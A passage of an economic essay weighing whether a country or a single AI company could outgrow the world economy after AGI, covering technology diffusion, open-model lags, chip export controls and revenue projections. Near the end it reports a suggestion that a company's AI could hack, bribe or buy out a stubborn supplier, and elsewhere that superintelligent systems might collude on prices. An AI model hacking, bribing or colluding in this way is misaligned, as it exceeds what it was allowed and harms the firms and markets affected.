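| One AI company buys the factory and charges it at cost | $50m | $950m | $50m |

If the AI company charges a monopoly fee, nine tenths of the value added counts toward American GDP, even though the robots are made in Germany. If it buys the factory instead, most of the value added stays in German GDP, but the $890 million of profit belongs to Americans.

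Germany could tax that profit. At 30 percent, it would collect $267 million, more than twice the factory's entire original output. Davidson sees this power to tax as a reason production abroad limits the leader. The American owner could reduce the tax by raising the fee it charges its own factory, which would move the profit to the United States. Governments already fight multinational companies over this, and Germany could tax the fee as well. The AI company could threaten to leave, but it would give up $850 million a year, while the factory could go back to earning $100 million. That gives Germany a decent fallback, as long as its other factories don't face foreign competitors that use the AI.

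Davidson also argues that production outside the United States would sustain itself, because each generation of robots would build the next one in the same place. This holds if local buyers can afford to keep the robots. If a factory in Germany makes $1 billion worth of robots, a German company that keeps $950 million of that value can buy 95 percent of them. But if the AI company collects $900 million in fees, it can buy 90 percent and ship them to Texas. So whoever receives the income from the first generation of robots will mostly decide where the second generation goes.

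### Would AI companies compete?

The outcome depends heavily on whether the sellers of AI compete. Davidson expects fierce competition among American companies, and points out that an American ban on selling abroad would cost them a lot of revenue and could hand their customers to Chinese companies. Buyers can encourage competition too. In *The intelligence is plenty but the workers are few*, the blogger danbjork recommends that governments make sure there are several suppliers of both AI models and data centres, to lower prices and the risk of lock-in.

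Two replies to Davidson's essay challenge this. Kokotajlo thinks a rival six months behind during an intelligence explosion would have a very uncompetitive product, so Chinese AI would offer German firms little protection. Another reply predicts that superintelligent systems would be clever enough to coordinate their prices, and that only very strong regulation could stop them. Such collusion is speculative, but it would produce the outcome in the table's monopoly row without a merger or government order.

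These critics use colonial trade as their historical example. In 1500, Europeans had good ships, but most of the world's labour and raw materials were elsewhere, and several European nations and companies competed to reach them. By Davidson's reasoning, Asian, African and American states should have captured most of the gains, but they didn't. Kokotajlo adds that Europeans later built factories, mines, plantations and railways on other continents, sometimes through fairly peaceful trade, and that having these assets abroad did not stop Europe from dominating. Davidson calls the analogy "chilling" but still thinks other governments' power to tax would make a difference.

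The example refutes the idea that owning scarce physical inputs guarantees a good price, but it is much weaker evidence for domination through growth alone. Colonial powers relied heavily on conquest, slavery and government-enforced monopolies. The East India Company, for instance, gained its position in India partly through conquest and monopoly. Germany today has its own courts, tax office and army, and it could buy AI from whichever company offered the lowest price. The colonial outcome would become a real prospect if those protections failed, but the leader would then be relying on force or the threat of it, not on growth alone.

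### Trading games for machines

Trade could help even a small leader if it buys the right things. Kokotajlo argues that a country the size of Israel could outgrow the world with a lead of some months, if nobody attacked or blockaded it. It would sell software, drugs, video games and consulting, and spend the proceeds on minerals, machines and other inputs for a robot economy. Each trade would be fair by value but would leave the leader better equipped to grow, because a machine tool can make more machines while a video game produces nothing further. He therefore measures shares of the world economy by their usefulness for future growth instead of by GDP. Once the leader held more than half by that measure, it could stop trading.

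This is the most serious challenge to the 50 percent threshold, because the leader never needs a majority of GDP. But the plan works only if partners keep selling machines they could use themselves. If robots were about to double every few months, the price of machine tools would soar, and German firms would have good reason to keep theirs. The robots would also have to multiply within months, before others have comparable AI. Davidson agrees that a country with more than half of the world's useful physical capital by that time could outgrow the rest, but he is less confident that machines could multiply so fast.

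The speed of machine building also determines how long the owners of physical capital keep their advantage over the owners of AI. In the earlier case, where σ is 0.5 and cognitive labour has just grown tenfold, the owners of physical capital at first receive 91 percent of joint income. If their capital doubled every year while cognitive labour stayed the same, the two sides' incomes would be equal again after 3.3 years. Until then, these partners would collect most of the income and so buy most of the new machines.

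Open competition among AI companies would probably keep a leader from outgrowing its partners, even without help from the partners' governments. A leader could avoid this by acting as a single seller. The American government could use an export tax or a licensing rule to make its companies act as one seller, but it could not tax or license AI that other countries had learned to build themselves.

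## Would others copy the leader's technology in time?

Copying a technology is usually easier than inventing it, because the follower already knows that it works and can often buy an example to study. Davidson considers this the strongest objection to his argument. If technology spreads quickly, followers lag by less time, and the leader may never get far enough ahead to dominate.

### How technology leaves a country

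A government that wanted to keep its country's technology at home would have to close six channels, each at a price.

| Channel | What followers gain | What the leader loses by closing it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sales of products and services | The use of the technology | Export income, and customers who turn to a rival supplier |
| Reverse engineering | A working copy to take apart | Most sales of the product, since any buyer can resell it |
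| Publication | Proof that a method works, and often the method | Free help from outside researchers |
| Training on a model's outputs | A cheaper model with many of the same abilities | Customers who want open access to the model |
| Spies and hackers | Designs, software and trade secrets | Research speed, because security rules slow people down |
| Movement of staff | Know-how that nobody has written down | Foreign talent, and people's freedom to change jobs |

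Publication can help followers even when it leaves out the details. Davidson's example is o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI announced it with a graph showing that its scores rose as it used more computing power per answer, and he thinks this alone made such models much easier to reproduce. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports in its essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that several other companies followed within months, in some cases using several times less computing power for training. Similarly, a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

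Physical products are harder to hide but also harder to copy. Davidson thinks no leader could realistically stop others from getting even one phone, chip or robot to take apart. Even if American companies sold robots only at home, a single buyer could ship one abroad. But taking a product apart doesn't always show how to make it. Davidson points out that ASML and TSMC keep their secrets in employees' heads and on computers with no internet connection. China has had plenty of advanced chips to study, but Epoch AI still considers it behind in making its own.

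A follower can also learn from the leader's AI by sending it many questions and training its own model to give similar answers, a practice loosely called distillation. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words) are enough to distill DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. The American company Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of training on the outputs of its model Claude, and one of them, MiniMax, may have collected 100 billion tokens.

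Copies made by distillation lose some ability. On a test of hard science questions, DeepSeek-R1 scores 71.5 percent, a model of nearly the same size trained on its answers scores 62.1 percent, and one about 25 times smaller scores 33.8 percent. Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the computing power a follower needs several times over, but probably not tenfold, which is roughly the disadvantage many Chinese developers face. To prevent distillation, an American company would have to restrict ordinary customers too, because their questions look much like a copier's. Even then, the best followers might not fall far behind. Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, a newsletter article on a strong model from the Chinese company Moonshot, argues that distillation contributed little to the model's success.

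Spying may matter less as AI takes over research. Kokotajlo expects that if a company's researchers were all AI systems, no human would know the important secrets, so a foreign agency would have nobody to recruit. He also thinks the leader would be much harder to hack because it would have better AI. Davidson agrees that recruiting insiders and hacking would both yield less, but he thinks they account for only a small part of the technology that spreads.

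Researchers currently carry knowledge to the leader as well as away from it. According to Epoch AI, junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power, and the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay. If the United States closed its laboratories to foreigners to stop leaks, it might lose more knowledge than it protected.

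### Why companies sell what a government might hoard

Suppose an American company can make a $10 million profit by selling a machine to a German firm, and German industry can save $200 million of research by studying the machine. The company would want to sell, because it loses almost nothing itself when America's technological lead shrinks. In Davidson's analysis, a government trying to outgrow the rest of the world would have to ban such sales, or allow them only when the buyer's country paid for what it learned. A ban would lower American GDP in the short term, since both sides profit from the trade, and arranging the payments would take very impressive coordination.

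AI companies would have a particularly strong reason to sell. Suppose an American company sells its AI to American manufacturers, who use it to invent new products. It can earn more by selling the same AI to German manufacturers, who can use it to copy those products. The American manufacturers would object, but only the government could stop the sale. Davidson thinks secrecy would be easier if a single company both owned the best AI and developed the products, because it would then lose money when others copied them.

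In his 2019 essay, Kokotajlo argued that a leading AI project could resist the pressure to sell. He thought it could live on money from investors, a parent company or a government for about five years while it kept its discoveries to itself. DeepMind, for example, was then losing about a billion dollars a year, and its parent company kept funding it. That seems plausible for a laboratory. But a country that wants to outgrow the world has to use its AI in thousands of factories, and as Kokotajlo wrote, whole economies leak far more than AI projects do.

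### Would copying speed up as much as invention?

In the discussion that followed Davidson's essay, Kokotajlo argued that the leader would not need to stop its technology from spreading, because it would spread too slowly to matter. Suppose China is progressing at 100 times the normal speed, while American engineers still need the usual time to take apart a Chinese product, work out how it works and adapt their factories. By the time they could sell a copy, China would have replaced the original many times over.

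Davidson replied that copying is also research, but easier, because the copier starts with clues such as the product itself. He saw no reason for AI to speed up designing from scratch more than copying. Suppose, for example, that a product takes two years to copy today, and that the leader's technology and economy both advance 100 times faster than now, so that its output doubles every 3.6 months instead of every 30 years. The last column gives the leader's share of the two economies' combined output if a follower of equal size stays behind by the time it takes to copy.

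| Speed-up in copying | Time to copy | Leader's progress meanwhile, at today's pace | Leader's share of joint output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2 years | 200 years | 99% |
| 10 times | 10 weeks | 20 years | 61% |
| 100 times | 1 week | 2 years | 51% |

If copying speeds up as much as everything else, faster progress doesn't increase the leader's share, which stays at the 51 percent that a two-year lead would give it today. If people still do the copying at their usual speed, the follower's share is very small.

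Davidson was imagining follower countries with powerful AI of their own or access to American AI, while Kokotajlo was imagining follower countries without it. Kokotajlo accepted that if Germany, France and Brazil each had a superintelligent workforce, copying might speed up almost as much as invention. But he expected one country to be alone at that level for months at least, and Chinese AI six months behind to be a poor substitute. He based this on *AI 2027*, a scenario he helped write, in which research at the leading project eventually runs 100 times faster than normal while a project six months behind still lacks AI that matches the best human researchers. Even if a follower needed only a month or two to copy a product, the product would probably be obsolete by then.

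Davidson then estimated that a six-month lead in such a scenario would mean about a millionfold difference in effective computing power (the amount of computing adjusted for better software). That is roughly equivalent to having 1,000 times as many researchers, who also think four times as fast and are much smarter. He conceded that Germany might well be unable to use Chinese AI to copy American products quickly enough. This is a large concession because the essay had counted on competition from Chinese AI as one reason American companies would keep selling abroad.

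He conceded only part of the argument. German companies might still be able to buy American AI, especially if two American projects were nearly tied. Software progress must also level off eventually, and a follower six months behind would then have roughly equal AI about six months later. If the industrial explosion still has years to go by then, the follower can join it in time.

The outcome then depends on how far the leader's machines can multiply in those six months. Suppose that when software levels off, the United States has 25.5 percent of the world's machines, matching its share of output, and that other countries' stocks stay constant. If American machines double once a year, the US share reaches about 33 percent in six months. To pass half, the US would need its machines to double every 3.9 months, and to reach 90 percent, every five and a half weeks. Davidson thinks it is hard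 to know whether machines would double in under three months so soon after software levelled off. Kokotajlo expects the intelligence and industrial explosions to overlap, so machines would already be multiplying quickly by then. He also thinks a leader would use those months to hold back its rivals with weapons or political manoeuvres, but it would then no longer be winning through growth alone.

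Much of the dispute therefore comes down to four facts:

- **The follower's lag in AI when machines begin to multiply.** A lag of weeks would favour Davidson, and a lag of a year would favour Kokotajlo.
- **Who can buy the leader's best AI, and for what.** Davidson asks whether American companies could instruct their AI not to help foreigners copy American technology. If they could, buying it would help followers much less.
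- **How much of copying is thinking.** AI could work out a robot's design in a day, but the copier would still have to build the factory. Even if a company instantly understood a rival's new AI model, Epoch AI notes, it would need perhaps three months to train its own.
- **How fast machines double once software levels off.** A doubling time of a year gives followers time to catch up, while a doubling time of a month does not.

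Nobody can measure the last of these in advance. Past technologies and today's AI give some idea of the other three.

### What happened to earlier technologies

Britain tried to keep the technology of the Industrial Revolution to itself by banning the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. According to Kokotajlo, this failed because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled blueprints and expertise past customs officials. The best-known example is Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill. He sailed for America in 1789 and had water-powered spinning machines running in Rhode Island by the end of 1790, about 21 years after Richard Arkwright patented the original in 1769. The bans may explain some of the delay, but the United States also had few people who could build or run such machines.

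Those 21 years did Britain's followers little harm because the British economy took longer than that to double. The same delay would be decisive in an economy that doubled every year. The British case therefore shows that a government struggles to stop skilled people and designs from leaving, but not that copies would arrive in time after AGI.

The Soviet atomic bomb shows how slow copying can be, even with excellent information. Soviet spies worked inside the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first bomb, but Kokotajlo notes that the Soviet Union needed four more years to build its own. It had to build reactors and plutonium plants before it could use what the spies had learned.

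In the twentieth century, Japan and China grew much faster than the richest countries by adopting technology those countries had already developed. Davidson uses this catch-up growth to show how strong diffusion can be. But it took decades, and richer countries were willing to trade with China and invest there. A country trying to outgrow the world would not be, so China's growth probably overstates what a follower could do against a leader that hoarded its technology.

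The economists Comin and Mestieri studied 25 technologies in 139 countries over about two centuries. They found that the delay before a technology reaches poor countries has shrunk, to about six years for the internet and six to eight for personal computers and mobile phones. But they also found that the gap between rich and poor countries in how intensively people use a technology after it arrives has widened. A poor country may get an AI model within months and still take decades to build an economy around it.

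Low wages are one plausible reason that poorer countries adopt technology later. Suppose a robot costs $40,000 a year to run and does the work of one person. A firm that pays its workers $40,000 a year can use it now, while a firm that pays $5,000 has to wait until the cost has halved three times. If the cost halves every three years, that takes nine years. If AI makes it halve every six months, it takes a year and a half. Lags that don't shrink as progress speeds up, such as the time needed to build a power station or train engineers, would help the leader most.

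### How far behind are followers today?

Countries without an AI industry can follow the leader cheaply by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many of the strongest come from Chinese companies. With these models, a German manufacturer can use fairly good AI whatever the American government decides.

Epoch AI compares open models with closed ones, which customers can use only through the developer's service, on an index that combines many tests. Since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, up from about three months in October 2025. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as widening slightly. A later entry in *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of findings, puts the lag on hacking tasks at six to seven months.

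For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested models' hacking ability, using 70 short tasks and an attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model released in June 2026, performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On the simulated network, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier.

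| Test | Measured by | How far open models trail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General ability, October 2025 | Epoch AI | About 3 months |
| General ability, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Spatial reasoning about furniture assembly, September 2026 | Epoch AI | About 7 months |
| Hacking, open models released January to September 2025 | AISI | 6 to 10 months |
| Hacking, open models of mid-2026 | AISI | 4 to 7 months |
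| Hacking, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |

These figures probably understate how far behind followers are, for several reasons. One is that they measure only the time since the leader reached the follower's present level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes this from the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level, which is harder to estimate. Epoch AI's four-month lag corresponds to eight points on its index, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI needed more than eight months to close that gap, and an open developer moving at the same pace would need as long.

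Developers can also tune their models to do well on well-known public tests. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests and estimates that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Applying that correction to Epoch AI's estimate also gives a gap of nearly eight months.

The strongest systems may not appear in such comparisons. Epoch AI's table marks Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician as unreleased and has no index score for it. A leader that stopped releasing its best models, or sold them only to selected customers, would also stop rivals from training on their outputs. The US government has begun to take an interest in releases, and by August 2026 the White House had a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed models for cyber risk. The framework reportedly didn't cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight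 AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

*Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) emphasises that a single figure for the gap between open and closed models also hides differences between kinds of work. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open model for hacking when it appeared, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. AISI warns that its result can't be used to predict whether open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

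Lags of this size matter only if growth is very fast. With a four-month lead over a follower of equal size, the leader's output would have to double every five and a half weeks for it to produce nine times as much as the follower. With an eight-month lead, it would have to double about every 11 weeks. Today's lags are therefore too short to let a leader pull away at the yearly doubling that Binder, Davidson and Hadshar expect at first. They would be long enough in the explosion Kokotajlo imagines, if they didn't shrink.

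Epoch AI thinks the gap between Chinese and American AI is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, and that it might widen once leading companies use their own best models to speed up their research. Access to new open models also depends on companies that could stop releasing them. Alibaba has recently shown signs of keeping more of its models closed, and Meta has wavered over whether to do the same. If China came close to AGI, its government might also want to hoard the technology, and Germany would then have to buy AI from one of two countries that were both trying to outgrow it.

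### Chip export controls as a test

Restrictions on AI chips are the closest thing to a national effort to slow the spread of the technology, and they show how hard such an effort is to sustain. According to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. It tightened the rules a year later to cover chips that companies such as Nvidia had designed to fall just below the limits.

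In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to extend the controls to the whole world. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The framework also covered the weights, or learned numbers, of certain advanced closed models. The threshold was 10^26 computing operations in training, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's summary, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The framework was a direct attempt to stop the spread of AI itself, but the government never enforced it.

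In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China its H200, a powerful chip but not its best. The following month the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Reuters reported that the government approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said the official in charge of export controls pressed his staff to approve sales faster. New York Times reporters who visited the listed address of one approved buyer found an empty building, according to Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*.

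The US had approved H200 exports to China, but as late as July 2026 a US official told Congress that very few of the chips had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Sales then grew quickly, and Nvidia reported $2.4 billion from licensed chips of that generation in the quarter to 25 October. It stopped shipping them in November without explaining why. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. Beijing had restricted imports to push its companies towards Chinese chips. So a follower may refuse technology that the leader lets it buy, in order to learn to make its own.

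Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries' data centres. A rule issued on 16 November 2026 is meant to close that gap and some smuggling routes. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, it requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that will give companies based in China and certain other countries more than about 750 H200s' worth of computing power. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The rule came four years after the first restrictions and eight months after American prosecutors charged three people over a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of technology, including AI servers, to China.

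The controls have still had some effect. Epoch AI names them as one reason Chinese developers lack computing power, which it considers the most important factor in competing at the frontier. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Yet the best Chinese models stayed within months of the American ones, so the controls limit how much AI China can run more than what its developers know. The limit on running AI might matter more after AGI, because a country's supply of AI labour would depend on its chips.

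### Who could keep technology at home?

Davidson doubts that the United States, as it is now, would make the effort needed. Companies would resist, and many Americans would object to cutting off other democracies and making everyone, including themselves, poorer so that their country could dominate.

He finds a bloc of the United States and its allies more likely to succeed because its members could agree on whom to exclude. Voters who would not accept a ban on selling AI to Germany might accept one on selling it to China, on grounds of national security or democracy. The bloc also contains ASML and TSMC, so it could withhold both chips and the machines that make them. Its companies would keep their largest rich markets, which would soften the loss of sales elsewhere. Chip controls already put part of this policy in place. Technology would still spread inside the bloc, so the allies together,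 rather than the United States alone, would probably outgrow everyone else.

The H200 sales are evidence against this forecast. Within months, the American government went from refusing sales to China to approving hundreds of thousands of chips, even though China is widely feared in Washington as a rival. Davidson's scenario depends on a policy lasting as long as the leader is pulling away, and the chip controls have changed direction several times in four years.

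His other candidate is a small group that has seized control of the American government. Such a group might seek power for its own sake and so accept a poorer country in return for a larger share of the world. It could also use AI systems that obeyed it to run the government and much of the economy, so it would need far less cooperation from officials and companies, who might otherwise refuse to block profitable sales. Davidson presents this as a possibility and does not estimate how likely it is. Even a dictatorship in Washington could only stop American technology from leaving the country. To outgrow the world, it would also need a long lead over Chinese developers, who could keep improving their own models and giving them away.

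## Could a single company do it?

Davidson expects technological diffusion to hold back a company less than a country, because a company that owned the best AI could choose not to sell it. A government that wants to keep its country's technology at home has to stop thousands of companies from selling it abroad. But the company lacks factories, machines and power stations, almost all of which belong to somebody else.

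### Hanson's UberTool

In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson asked readers to imagine they were venture capitalists judging a plan by UberTool, a hypothetical company, to dominate most industries. UberTool has found a set of tools that improve one another: tool A helps engineers make a better tool B, B helps them make a better C, and C helps them make a better A. The prize is so large that even a tiny chance of success could justify investing, so Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that UberTool has even that chance.

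Hanson's test case was the American engineer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools, and he led a skilled team that worked on them for years. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. Hanson thought the project had close to ideal conditions for an UberTool. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. The tools had not made the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools themselves. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software in advance would have helped much, because Engelbart's group would still have been one team without a large community of builders and users.

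Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. The lead tends to be large when each win makes the next one easier, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. It tends to be small when information leaks, or when firms need inputs from each other, because suppliers then share the winner's gains. He put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1 percent, and guessed that Yudkowsky put it at over 10 percent.

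Yudkowsky accepted the list but added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought this helped explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. It is a good reason not to rely too heavily on the Engelbart case, because Engelbart's tools only helped people think, whereas an AI that does research could improve itself without waiting for people.

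In a later post, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson does expect the world economy to go through a transition some time in the next few centuries, after which it may double every few months. But he expects the whole economy to speed up, and notes that individual innovations are typically tiny compared with the economy.

### The race for physical capital

In an appendix to the Forethought essay, Davidson describes how a company might outgrow everyone else. It would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, which it might gain through a burst of progress after automating AI research before its rivals. It could then protect its lead by buying most of the world's AI chips, since it would earn more from each chip with its better software and attract more investors with its better demonstrations. It could also lobby for favourable regulation or sabotage its rivals. While the monopoly lasted,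 the company would control nearly all of the world's cognitive labour, because AI would do far more thinking than people.

The company would then have to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital before its monopoly ended. Davidson puts the world's stock at about $400 trillion, or four times a world output of $100 trillion. The company could not buy that much, because spending $1 trillion a year, which is more than the US government spends on physical capital, would buy only 0.25 percent of the world's stock each year. It would have to start with a small stock of machines and use them to build more.

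Suppose the company has $1 trillion of machines and nine months of monopoly left. To reach $400 trillion, it has to double its stock of machines about 8.6 times, or roughly once a month. At one doubling a year, Davidson's estimate for the period just after AGI, this would take nearly nine years. By then other countries and companies would have AGI too, and their much larger stock of machines would be growing just as fast. He therefore thought the company would probably fail.

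A reader asked why Davidson had used the doubling time just after AGI, when machines would presumably multiply faster later on. He replied that he was thinking of learning by doing. If the rest of the world reaches AGI while it still has more machines than the company, it will build more machines in its next doubling than the company has ever built, and from then on its stock will double faster than the company's. But he conceded that much smarter AI could weaken this argument.

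He now measures the company's lead from the end of the software intelligence explosion, the period in which AI systems rapidly improve their own software without needing many more chips. Until then, a rival that has reached AGI is still far behind, because the company's AI keeps getting better. Once software levels off, the company has to win the race for machines before its rival's AI catches up. Starting later helps the company, because by then it has better AI and has had longer to experiment with robots.

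Davidson suggests the most plausible scenarios combine a lead of about six months, $250 billion of physical capital, and a stock of machines that doubles every month at first and faster after that. A company could probably raise the money. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026 and raised another $107.3 billion when it went public in November. The total is about $239 billion, although the company has already committed much of it to computing power.

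To grow from $250 billion to $400 trillion in six months, the stock has to double 10.6 times, or about once every 17 days. The company could start more slowly if its growth sped up along the way. The last column of the table assumes that the growth rate doubles with every three doublings of the stock, which is within the range that Davidson and Hadshar infer for robots.

| Starting capital | Time left | Doublings needed | Doubling time, if constant | Doubling time at the start, if growth speeds up |
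| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 trillion | 9 months | 8.6 | 32 days | 73 days |
| $1 trillion | 6 months | 8.6 | 21 days | 49 days |
| $250 billion | 9 months | 10.6 | 26 days | 69 days |
| $250 billion | 6 months | 10.6 | 17 days | 46 days |

A company's starting capital matters much less than the length of its lead. With a quarter as much money, it needs only two more doublings to reach the same size, but with half the lead, it needs machines that multiply twice as fast.

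If the company's capital doubled every month at a constant rate, $250 billion would become $16 trillion in six months, about 4 percent of all physical capital. If growth sped up as in the last column, the company would reach $400 trillion in about four months. So Davidson's scenario is possible in theory, but only if machines can double every month when the race starts. If doubling took a year at first, the company would need about four years to reach $400 trillion with the same acceleration, far longer than any lead in AI today.

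Davidson thinks a company's chances are better than he first thought, but he would still bet against it. He is unsure that machines would multiply fast enough, and the company would also have to keep its monopoly, get good terms from its suppliers and avoid government intervention. Kokotajlo is more optimistic about the speed. He puts the chance that superintelligent AI could design and build very small self-copying machines in under three months at between 5 and 50 percent, and Davidson agrees that the chance is above 5 percent. Kokotajlo suggests the AI might do this by paying thousands of laboratories to run experiments in parallel.

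### Can better thinking make up for fewer machines?

A company with far better AI but far fewer machines than its rivals might still improve its machines faster than they do. Davidson sketched a model that could help settle the question. Let A be the quality of the technology for making machines, K the machines an actor builds in a given period, and C its cognitive labour. The technology then improves at the rate

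g_A = (K^a × C^(1−a))^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent a, between 0 and 1, measures how much progress depends on building things rather than thinking about them. Suppose the rest of the world builds 1,600 times as many machines as the company, which is the ratio of $400 trillion to $250 billion. If a is 0.2, the company needs only about six times as much cognitive labour to progress as fast as the rest of the world. If a is 0.5, it needs 1,600 times as much, and if a is 0.8, over 6 trillion times as much.

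Davidson roughly estimates that a six-month lead would mean 1,000 times as many researchers thinking four times as fast, which amounts to at least 4,000 times as much cognitive labour. That would be enough if a were below about 0.53. Nobody knows the value of a for robots that don't exist yet. Engineers can test many designs in simulation, which suggests a low value, but they also learn a great deal from machines that break in use.

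The exponent λ also matters, because when it is below 1, research done all at once achieves less than the same amount spread over time. Suppose for simplicity that λ is 0.5 and progress depends only on the number of machines built. Building 1,600 machines in one month then gives 40 units of progress, while building 160 a month for ten months gives about 126. This favours the company, which must double about ten times in a row and can learn from each doubling, while the rest of the world could build as many machines in a single doubling. Davidson thinks this could make a big difference.

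The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If machines and cognitive labour double together, the technology eventually doubles once for every β/λ doublings of these inputs. The acceleration in the table corresponds to a β three times λ. If β were ten times λ, growth would speed up so slowly that the company would need machines that multiplied very fast from the start.

### Suppliers who can wait

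Kokotajlo thinks a company could outgrow the rest of the world without its government's help. As in his proposal for a small country, it would sell ordinary products to pay for a robot industry that could expand itself. It would keep its best AI for its own use and sell the second-best, which would still be much better than anything its rivals offered. Once its industry outproduced everyone else's, money would be almost worthless, so it would not matter how much the company had spent.

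Davidson replied that the leading company could grow much faster by working with existing companies, which might demand a large part of the gains. For example, combining the leader's AI with ASML's knowledge might produce far better chip-making machines. ASML has no real competitor, and if it doesn't like the leader's offer, it can wait six months and work with the runner-up. The leader would lose its whole advantage in that time, while ASML would lose six months of profit. Davidson thinks many other parts of the chip industry have monopolies as strong as TSMC's. If the leader needed five such suppliers and all six companies split the gains equally, it would keep a sixth.

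Kokotajlo expects the company's AI to find ways around a stubborn supplier. The AI could hack ASML, buy it, bribe its employees to leave, or pay its suppliers to work for the AI company, which could then build its own machines in less than six months. Davidson doubts that hacking would work, since firms like ASML already keep their secrets offline, and points out that ASML built its factories with many years' worth of its suppliers' output. Even a far more efficient newcomer would need months, and if it needed nearly six, that would use up most of a six-month lead.

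Davidson thinks the strongest argument that a single company could dominate is that it could sabotage its rivals. If it could stop all of them from developing comparable AI for years, ASML would have no other AI developer to wait for. But a company that relied on sabotage, hacking and bribery would no longer be winning through growth alone, and governments would have obvious grounds to stop it.

Today's leading AI companies depend on their suppliers far more than UberTool would. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments at $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing power. That is about 11 years of revenue at October's rate. Suppliers also own part of the company. The Tech Portal reports that Amazon and Google each hold stakes worth more than $100 billion at the offering price, and that AMD, Broadcom,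 Nvidia and TSMC were among the companies that invested another $26 billion. If Anthropic grew rapidly, a large part of the gains would go to these companies. The seven co-founders together hold 50.1 percent of the votes, so control is more concentrated than ownership.

### Extrapolating AI companies' revenue

The revenue of AI companies has grown so fast that it can look as if one of them might outgrow the world economy without any robots. *the tables have turned on ai sceptics* (2026) points out that Anthropic tripled its revenue in one quarter of 2026, a pace that would multiply it by about 80 in a year. The essay warns against extending that pace over the whole year, which would take annualised revenue from about $10 billion to about $800 billion. Actual annualised revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October, roughly eight times that starting level. Revenue had also grown about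 ninefold in 2025, so Anthropic has recently grown roughly tenfold a year.

OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). If both companies kept growing tenfold a year, they would match this year's world output of $128 trillion in early 2030:

| Company | Annualised revenue | Compared with world output | Years to match it | Date |
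| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | $81 billion | 0.06% | 3.2 | January 2030 |
| OpenAI | $50 billion | 0.04% | 3.4 | April 2030 |

The date hardly depends on the starting figures. Annualised revenue, or run rate, projects recent sales over a full year, and OpenAI's version combines active subscriptions with a projection of recent usage. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Mills, 2026) gives a figure for late September about $20 billion higher than the Hindustan Times article implies. Starting from $70 billion instead of $50 billion would bring the date forward by less than two months.

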